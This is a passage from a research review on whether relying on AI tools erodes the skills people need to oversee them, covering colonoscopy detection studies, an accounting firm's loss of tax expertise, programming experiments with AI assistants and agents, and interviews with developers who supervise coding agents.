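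Waymo probably has much of the missing data, because it scores operators on correctness and speed and retests them every six months. If it tests them only after retraining, the results would show whether the training works but not how much skill the job itself preserves. Testing the same operators just before retraining, with recorded scenes in which the vehicle proposes a bad plan, would come much closer to measuring whether they still know enough to oversee the vehicle.

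## Have doctors and accountants lost skill to automated systems?

Clinics routinely record what doctors find in colonoscopies, whereas driverless-taxi companies don't publish their operators' test scores. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill at finding them is the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Researchers can use these records to compare doctors' unaided detection rates before and after a clinic introduces an AI tool.

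### A six-point fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Late in 2021 the centres installed an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months or so before it arrived and in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

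The share of unaided examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) before the tool arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. With the tool on, they found one in 25.3 percent of examinations (186 of 734).

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. A rate p from n examinations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.60 points for the first period and 1.64 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(1.60² + 1.64²), or 2.29 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about nine times in a thousand.

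The fall was very uneven, as the results for each centre show.

| Centre | Before the tool | After, without the tool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the fall would be 4.5 points and the interval would include zero. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male ones. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the high rates at some centres may partly reflect luck in the first period, followed by a return to normal. That could explain why the fall was steepest at those centres, but not why rates fell at all four, since centres with an unlucky first period should have improved.

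### Lost skill, less effort or different patients?

The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Age can't explain much of the fall in detection. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and differences between doctors, the fall in detection became slightly larger.

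The researchers couldn't adjust for every difference between patients in the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the vacant appointments to people on their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients in each period had come for an examination.

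Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have left doctors tired or rushed. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. The doctors had stopped doing screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

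Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. The numbers support this doubt. The volunteers in most studies of skill decay stop practising, but these doctors each did about 34 of their later examinations, nearly half, without the tool. They had each used the tool perhaps 40 to 60 times, after doing more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Even with the tool on, they steered the camera and looked at the picture themselves.

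A habit can change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the tool was on, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret the reduced eye movement as a sign that doctors look for the tool's markings instead of searching for growths. A doctor with this habit might keep waiting for markings when the tool is off.

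The best check on effort would be how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. The study has no record of this, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. The examinations with the tool on provide a weaker check. If the doctors had slackened only on days without the tool, they should have found adenomas at least as often as before on days with it. They found them in 25.3 percent of those examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. The drop could be chance, but it is weak evidence of a cause that affected both types of day, such as different patients, fatigue, or doctors relying too much on the tool while it was on.

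In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the tool to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing every part of the bowel wall. If so, some other result should have improved, but none of the Polish results did. The doctors found advanced adenomas at almost exactly the same rate as before, and the number of examinations in which they failed to reach the far end of the bowel rose from four to eight. The steady rate for advanced adenomas is still reassuring, because it suggests that the doctors were mostly missing less dangerous growths.

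In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori call their study hypothesis-generating. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, but changed habits and different patients are more likely causes than skill decay.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. Other researchers have looked for the same effect in endoscopists and not found it.

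*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked detection at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had AI tools in half of its examination rooms, and its doctors worked both with and without them. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over the period. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before the centre installed the tools maintained a higher rate, and the rest showed no significant change.

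Three years is long enough for skill decay to show, so this is better evidence against decay than the Polish study is for it. But doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss. The researchers tracked the trend after the tools arrived, so they might have missed a sudden change of habit at the start.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to a worrying difference in the Japanese results, where the detection rate for invasive cancer was 1.8 percent in the group without AI and 0.7 percent in the group with it. They suggest that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged 20.6 mm across, were too large for the tool to make much difference. They thought unmeasured differences between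 the patients were a more likely explanation.

The counts in that reply make the gap look smaller. The doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without it and 72 with it. In a group of 2,356 patients, 31 cancers would be 1.3 percent, not the published 1.8, so the published percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, not of patients. If a tool helps doctors find many more small growths, the share that are serious will fall even if the doctors miss nothing. The gap in cancers remains, and one that large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. This dispute is about what doctors miss while using the tool, not whether they have lost skill.

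The newest replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), shares a researcher, Mori, with the Polish study. For the replication, 13 Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

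| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' rate was higher at the end than at the start, but mainly because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did find better later performance among trainees who had learned with AI.)

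The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. The same calculation as before puts the change for experienced Norwegian doctors between a 4.9-point fall and a 2.7-point rise. That makes a lasting fall of six points unlikely, but a fall of three or four would fit both studies. The Norwegian researchers also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones doctors in Poland were missing.

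The timing also differed, as the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without the tool, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Such fading would fit a lapsed habit well, but the Norwegians could also have regained a lost skill during the last phase, when the experienced doctors did an average of 174 examinations each.

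### What the tool adds, and who relies on it

If using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, many trials have overstated its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors who perform the unaided examinations in such trials may also use the tool. A meta-analysis of 44 trials found a detection rate of 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without, but some of that eight-point gap could come from a decline in doctors' unaided performance.

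A study in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals largely avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared facilities that received AI devices with facilities that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities with devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without. The devices therefore added about 4.9 points. This gain is smaller than in the trials, perhaps because the trials exaggerate the benefit or because doctors in ordinary practice ignore the device or leave it off. If access to AI did weaken unaided detection at these hospitals, the benefit still outweighed the harm.

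How much a doctor relies on the tool may depend on experience. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while mid-career doctors did their own searching and used the tool as a backup. Most late-career doctors stopped using it because they found the false alarms distracting and doubted that it helped.

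Thirteen interviews can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest another way to read the Norwegian results. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection even while it was on, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, their steady performance afterwards is weak evidence of what happens to people who do rely on AI.

### The accountants who weren't worried

In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But worry is a poor guide to actual loss. The clearest case of lost skill comes from accountants who had felt quite safe from it.

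*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. From 2008 the firm used a program to account for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. This work is hard because the rules for company accounts and for tax differ. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 of its value in the first year's accounts but €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. The program did this automatically and produced a finished tax form.

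In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that couldn't do this. The accountants had asked for features in the new system, but they couldn't name everything they needed because they no longer knew everything the old program did. According to an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), one omission was a supposed "luxury feature" that in fact recorded these differences. Nobody recorded them by hand either. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures didn't match, and the firm had to pay the old program's makers to trace the errors.

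The accountants lacked skills for different reasons. One, whom the researchers call Sue, had done the work by hand before 2008 and had forgotten much of it. Another, Amy, had started at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts, which is an example of never-skilling.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as two cycles that reinforce each other. In one, accountants hand a tedious task to a program, and nothing goes wrong. They gradually stop checking its reports, following what it does, and keeping up with tax law. As their skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand, so they depend on the program more. The program could show how it made its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked.

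The other cycle occurred at the level of the firm, where managers saw no reason to insist on training because the program saved time and drew no complaints. They sent one employee to outside courses and expected that person to teach the rest. Amy often stopped listening during these sessions because the program already applied the rules for her. The trained employee left soon after the firm dropped the program, which made the loss much worse.

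People at every level took the lack of errors as a sign that nothing was wrong. The accountants saw correct reports, and their team leader saw satisfied clients. The senior managers who withdrew the program didn't realise how much work it was doing. While it ran, the accountants didn't have to use their old skill, so nobody found out they had lost it.

The accountants recovered by studying tax law, taking compulsory courses and working backwards from the old program's results. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. Some of the improvement was first-time learning, but it still took far longer than a short refresher course.

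The evidence is limited because only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skill in 2008 or 2015. The researchers also worked out the two cycles from these interviews, so the same case can't confirm them. But the missing entries in clients' accounts don't depend on anyone's memory. The accountants had also gone seven years with very little practice at the difficult parts of the work, which makes skill decay much more plausible here than in Poland.

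### Would they have caught a mistake?

The accountants were legally responsible for the program's reports, so in a sense they were its overseers. They filed the reports without checking them properly, and when the tax agency had a question, one of them pasted in the program's suggested answer. Because the program almost never made a mistake, this did no visible harm, but nobody knows whether the accountants would have noticed one. The errors that exposed their lack of skill came after the program was gone.

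For endoscopists, unaided performance is closer to oversight performance, because a doctor can correct the tool's failure to mark a growth only by finding the growth without help. This matters most for growths that the tool is bad at finding. In the veterans' hospitals, the devices did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer, so patients there still depended on doctors to find them unaided. Budzyń and colleagues left these lesions out of their detection rate, so the Polish study can't show whether the doctors had become worse at finding them.

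Researchers could test oversight directly by showing endoscopists recordings in which the tool misses some growths, and counting how many of those growths the doctors find before and after months of using the tool. None of these studies did this. A doctor might do well without the tool but still overlook a growth when the tool is on and marks nothing.

The colonoscopy tool only marks places on a screen and the accounting program followed fixed rules, so neither was an AI agent. An agent doing the same accounts would probably make some mistakes. These might keep accountants alert in a way that the reliable program did not, but only if the accountants could recognise them. Amy didn't know that anyone had to record the depreciation differences, so she probably wouldn't have noticed if an agent had left them out.

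## Do programmers understand work they delegate to AI?

A skilled programmer can miss an agent's mistake because she doesn't understand the program it is working on. Suppose she has just joined a company that sells concert tickets. Her skill applies to any program, but she doesn't yet know how this company's software reserves a seat or which part of it issues refunds. A month later she will know the software better but be no more skilled. A student who has memorised one script from a tutorial knows that script but lacks the skill to work on other programs.

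Understanding a particular program is usually easier to acquire than programming skill. A skilled newcomer can usually work out an unfamiliar program by reading it, whereas the accountants who lost their grasp of fixed assets needed about two years to recover it. Programmers used to get both understanding and skill by writing programs, which showed them how the programs worked and kept them in practice. If an AI agent writes the program, they may get neither.

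### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the Anthropic trial with 52 software engineers, tested whether programmers gain a skill when AI helps them. None of the engineers had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search.

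Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with questions on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these topics because people need them to check code that an AI has written. The gap between the average scores, 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without it, would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.)

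The AI assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. It saved significantly more in a 20-person pilot, but several people working without it got stuck on ordinary Python, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors of their own, typically three, compared with one for people who had it. In this kind of code, a programmer who leaves out the word "await" creates a job that never runs. Python prints a warning, and the programmer has to learn what "await" does to get rid of it. Someone who pastes in correct code never sees the warning. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary how many errors people ran into, and they hadn't planned the comparison between question types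 in advance.

Anthropic describes the engineers as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced people may learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it.

### Does it matter how people use the assistant?

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers who had the assistant into six groups.

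| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
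| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the engineers who had no assistant. The assistant may still have lowered their scores, because they chose how to use it, and a curious engineer may both ask more questions and learn more from any task. The group without AI presumably included curious engineers too, but its average also includes everyone else's scores. If, hypothetically, the curious engineers in that group averaged 80 percent, then the assistant would have lowered scores even among people who used it well.

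Typing more didn't seem to help. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

Comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be misleading, as an experiment on fractions shows. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some people use an AI assistant on a series of problems and then removed it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the test problems, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Those who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89 percent, compared with only 77 percent for the control group, which never had an assistant.

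Ignoring an assistant can't teach anyone fractions, so the 37 people who ignored it were probably better at the problems or more determined from the start, even though an easy pretest had found no significant difference between the groups. The same could be true of the engineers who asked about concepts. To find out whether asking questions protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign who asks them.

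### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues mainly studied whether people keep trying after they lose access to AI. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. None involved programming. People worked for 10 to 15 minutes, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping a problem suggested that someone didn't want to try.

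| Trial | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The second trial instead used a pretest without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, so the evidence that people do worse is stronger than the evidence that they give up.

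People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so something else probably explains the gap. The control group had just practised on similar problems, which could explain part of it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that work feels harder to do by hand after an AI has been doing it in seconds. If so, a developer who is able to trace a fault might stop looking too early. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the reluctance might wear off within an hour.

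### A game that an agent built

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied whether people understand a program they made with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. It is like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, except that players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

Half of the students used an agent that edited their files and summarised its changes. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The researchers had measured the students' skill beforehand with a short quiz on web programming.

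The agent users built more accurate games in less time. The researchers then gave each student a surprise quiz of 12 questions, which another AI model had tailored to the code the student had just submitted. Some questions tested memory, such as which of two equivalent pieces of code was the student's own. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or what would happen if it changed. For example, the game's web page might have a line labelled "status" that announces whose turn it is, and the program finds that line by its label. If someone changes only the label, to "game-status", the line no longer updates, because the program still looks for the old name.

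| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The average of the four rows is about 67 percent for agent users and 84 percent for chatbot users. The widest gap is the least relevant to oversight. People naturally recognise lines they have typed, and a reviewer doesn't need to remember which of two equivalent versions is in the file. The gap in understanding what the code is for is more worrying, because without that understanding it is hard to judge whether the code does its job.

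The last row is probably the closest to checking an agent's proposed edit, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the game behaved even if they didn't know the code.

### Could they extend it without the agent?

As a final test, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own games: a win for occupying all four corners, different colours for the two players, and a reset button. This time everyone could use only the chatbot. The students who had previously used the agent did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

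The agent users had also started from better games, and adding a way of winning is easier when the game already detects wins. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the first game, the agent users' small advantage reversed. In one model, better starting code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points out of 100, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20.

This account is reasonable, but comparing students whose first games were equally good may mean comparing stronger programmers with weaker ones. A chatbot user probably needed ability to make an excellent first game, whereas an agent user could have got one by pasting in the instructions. The researchers also adjusted for the skill quiz, which helps, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure a programmer's ability. It is safer to conclude that the two groups extended their games about equally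 well, although the agent users had a head start.

Students who did well on the skill quiz understood their code better, whichever tool they used. They also built better first games than weaker students when using the chatbot, but not when using the agent. An employer who looked only at the finished games would have trouble telling which agent users were skilled. The skilled students' better understanding also suggests that skill helps people understand code they didn't write, so losing that skill would make each new program from an agent harder to check.

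### How a working game stays a mystery

Balepur and colleagues argue that writing code makes people work out how its parts fit together, while prompting and reviewing let them avoid it. Consistent with this, nearly 80 percent of the students' prompts to the agent copied a requirement from the task sheet. A student might paste in the request for a status line, see the line appear in the preview, accept all the changes and paste in the next requirement. The student would finish the game after about six prompts without having to find out how the program updates that line.

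One student, U31, found it helpful that the agent already had the context from the files. The agent's comments showed U31 where to put new parts when extending the game, but they didn't explain how the whole program worked. U31 hadn't reviewed all of the code, which made it "much harder to understand everything". Another student, U46, rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

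Careful reviewing was associated with better understanding. Students who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the comprehension questions, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted edits simply by sending another prompt. But the careful reviewers had also done better on the skill quiz, and even they scored below the average chatbot user.

In this study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average understanding score of any prompt group, 64 percent. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, however, people who asked for explanations did well. Perhaps the students asked because they were already confused. Neither result is a good basis for advice, because the groups were small and people chose their own prompts.

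The students judged fairly accurately how well they understood their code. Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups the ratings correlated with actual scores. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. An overseer may likewise approve a program despite knowing that they don't understand it.

### Finding planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing oversight than the study by Balepur and colleagues, which didn't ask students to find mistakes in their code. Oertel and colleagues studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The experimenter then planted errors in all three programs,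 for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

| Program | Errors found | Average time | Correct code wrongly marked as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% of marks |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% of marks |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% of marks |

The same people did all three tasks, so a difference in skill can't explain these results. People missed 20 percent of the errors in code they had written with the assistant and 11.5 percent in code they had written alone. Understanding a product less well can therefore weaken oversight even when a person's skill hasn't changed. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the difference between the first two rows was barely significant (p = 0.043) on a measure that combined speed and errors found. The disadvantage with unfamiliar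 code was much clearer.

With the assistant, people spent about ten minutes less programming and only half a minute more searching for errors. They also missed about one more error for every three programs, each of which contained four. That trade-off could be good for a hobby website but terrible for a payment system. People could have used some of the saved time for extra checks, but the screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they checked the two programs. Ten participants admitted that they had looked at the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

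The experiment may overstate the benefit of writing code by hand. The experimenter planted errors in correct programs, so participants who remembered the original could spot a change without much analysis. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors this way in their own code and 34 percent in the code written with the assistant. Memory wouldn't help them in the same way if an agent got something wrong from the start, because there would be no correct version to remember.

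However, people who use a chat assistant still have to fit the code together. Someone who lets an agent edit the files and never opens them may be closer to the third row, where a third of the errors were missed.

### Studies that found no harm

Other experiments found little or no effect. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about existing code and averaged 3.22 correct with AI help and 3.23 without it. They reacted 11 percent slower to a separate signal when using AI, which suggests a heavier mental load, though they didn't report one.

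In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to change existing programs worked faster and passed more tests, but the researchers detected no difference in how well they understood the programs. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants who understood more had repeatedly inspected and revised the code. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. However, those who let the AI direct the work struggled to understand the code and to apply what they had learned in other contexts.

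These results may conflict less with those of Balepur and colleagues than they appear to. When people work on an existing program, neither group wrote it, so even the group without AI lacks an author's knowledge of it. AI may damage understanding most when it writes code that a person would otherwise have written.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. Bassner and colleagues (*Knowledge Markers*, 2026) compared programming students who had an AI tutor, a general chatbot or no AI, and found that students with either tool learned no more than those without AI. This suggests that the tools didn't improve learning, but it isn't evidence that they harmed it.

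*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) contrasts most directly with Liu and colleagues' study. It was a randomised experiment that also removed the AI and tested people again. People who had used the AI did no worse than the others on average, and those with less education did modestly better. The follow-up came straight after the main task, though, and didn't test the same skills on a new task. The result is evidence that people can keep some benefit from AI's help for a short time, but it is weak evidence about whether they learned a skill.

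### After the session ends

Shen and Tamkin, Balepur and colleagues, and Oertel and colleagues each tested people within a single session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) tested students again two days later. They gave 55 students three problems in C, with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI features. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89 percent against the web search users' 69, but remembered less about the tasks and their solutions. On questions about these, they scored 41 percent against 53 immediately afterwards, and 39 against 52 two days later.

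The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster. This may be partly because they spent 16 minutes on the problems, while the others spent 24. Bergh and colleagues also cite an early trial in which AI help had no significant effect on how much Python beginners retained, either immediately or a week later.

Longer studies of professionals have recorded behaviour and opinions instead of testing skill. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and also deleted more. The engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reported a modest shift over the study period towards checking.

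In a survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they less often used a debugger, which runs a program one line at a time, to step through code. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. This work might maintain their skills if they still diagnose the bugs themselves, but not if they paste each error message into a chat window.

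The experiments also used older models, including GPT-4o in Shen and Tamkin's trial and GPT-4.1 in Balepur and colleagues'. Better models could widen the gap in understanding, because a person can get a larger program from a single prompt and has fewer failures to investigate. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant they tested, for a similar reason. But a better agent might also write simpler code, and in Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users with shorter programs understood them better.

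The programs were also tiny. The agent users' main file had about 125 lines, which one person can hold in mind. Developers at large companies routinely maintain code that colleagues wrote years ago, so they have never understood all of it. They may lose little by delegating one more part, as long as they have the skill to read that part when it breaks.

A separate question is whether years of delegation would wear down that skill or stop beginners from developing it. To find out, researchers would need to give a program that was new to everyone to people who had delegated for a long time and to similar people who had not, then compare the errors they found. This would be much better evidence of a difference in skill than testing developers on programs they had made with an agent, where a poor score could simply mean that they had never read the code.

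## How do people oversee agents, and does expertise help?

In the programming experiments, researchers chose the task and when to test people. At work, developers decide what to hand over to agents, how closely to watch them and when to stop checking. Field studies of these decisions rarely measure how many errors developers miss, but they do show when developers use their knowledge of the work.

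### Before, during and after

Much of the oversight takes place before the agent writes anything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers kept files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. One had learned as "a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would decide an important technical question one way in one part and differently in another hours later, until the parts no longer fitted together. To prevent this, the developer had to know in advance which questions were important.

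Few of these developers watched the agent while it worked, and most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as a task taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so it was easier to wait for the result. How carefully developers reviewed the result depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

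Park and colleagues treated waiting as a separate stage because the developers in their study insisted that it was different from monitoring. Some used the time to plan a task for another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Of the 1,114 passages about supervising agents that the researchers found in online discussions, about a third concerned reviewing and fewer than 4 percent concerned fixing code by hand. These figures are only a rough guide, because people don't post about their work in proportion to the time it takes. But if developers fix so little code by hand, they get little of the practice that most resembles their old job. One developer deliberately rewrote a risky function now and then without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

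It can be hard to tell from a finished result how an agent produced it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks, such as computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot. The team runs each task under fixed conditions, then examines the output, the logs and any failures. Some results looked complete but depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

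Suppose an agent compares gene activity in treated and untreated cells, but misaligns two tables by one row when joining them, so that every measurement gets the wrong sample's label. The resulting plot will still look plausible. A biologist who expects the treatment to switch on a particular gene may wonder why the plot doesn't show this and check the tables. Someone who knows only how to run the agent has no reason to be suspicious.

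Gaube and colleagues require an overseer to have understanding and the power to act. Passi and Singh argue that people also need to be able to see what the agent did. The biology team had time to check this because evaluating agents was its job, but a researcher with a deadline may never read the logs.

### Good enough checking

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts when reviewing. Besides relying on the agent's plan and on passing tests, they skimmed the output for anything odd and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

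Passing tests are weaker proof if the agent also wrote the tests. Suppose a developer at the ticket company asks for refunds "up to 24 hours before", meaning before the concert. The agent takes it to mean before the ticket goes on sale to the public, and writes both the code and a test to match. The test passes because it and the code are based on the same misunderstanding. Some of the developers were aware of this problem. One said that people should take full responsibility for the tests, and that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured exactly what was wanted. The developer at the ticket company would still need to know enough about refunds to write the right tests.

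Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the shortcut most relevant to expertise. One developer said they usually had to trust the agent when it used a library they had never worked with. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit". This developer made as much effort as someone reading every line of familiar code, but probably couldn't have caught the same mistakes.

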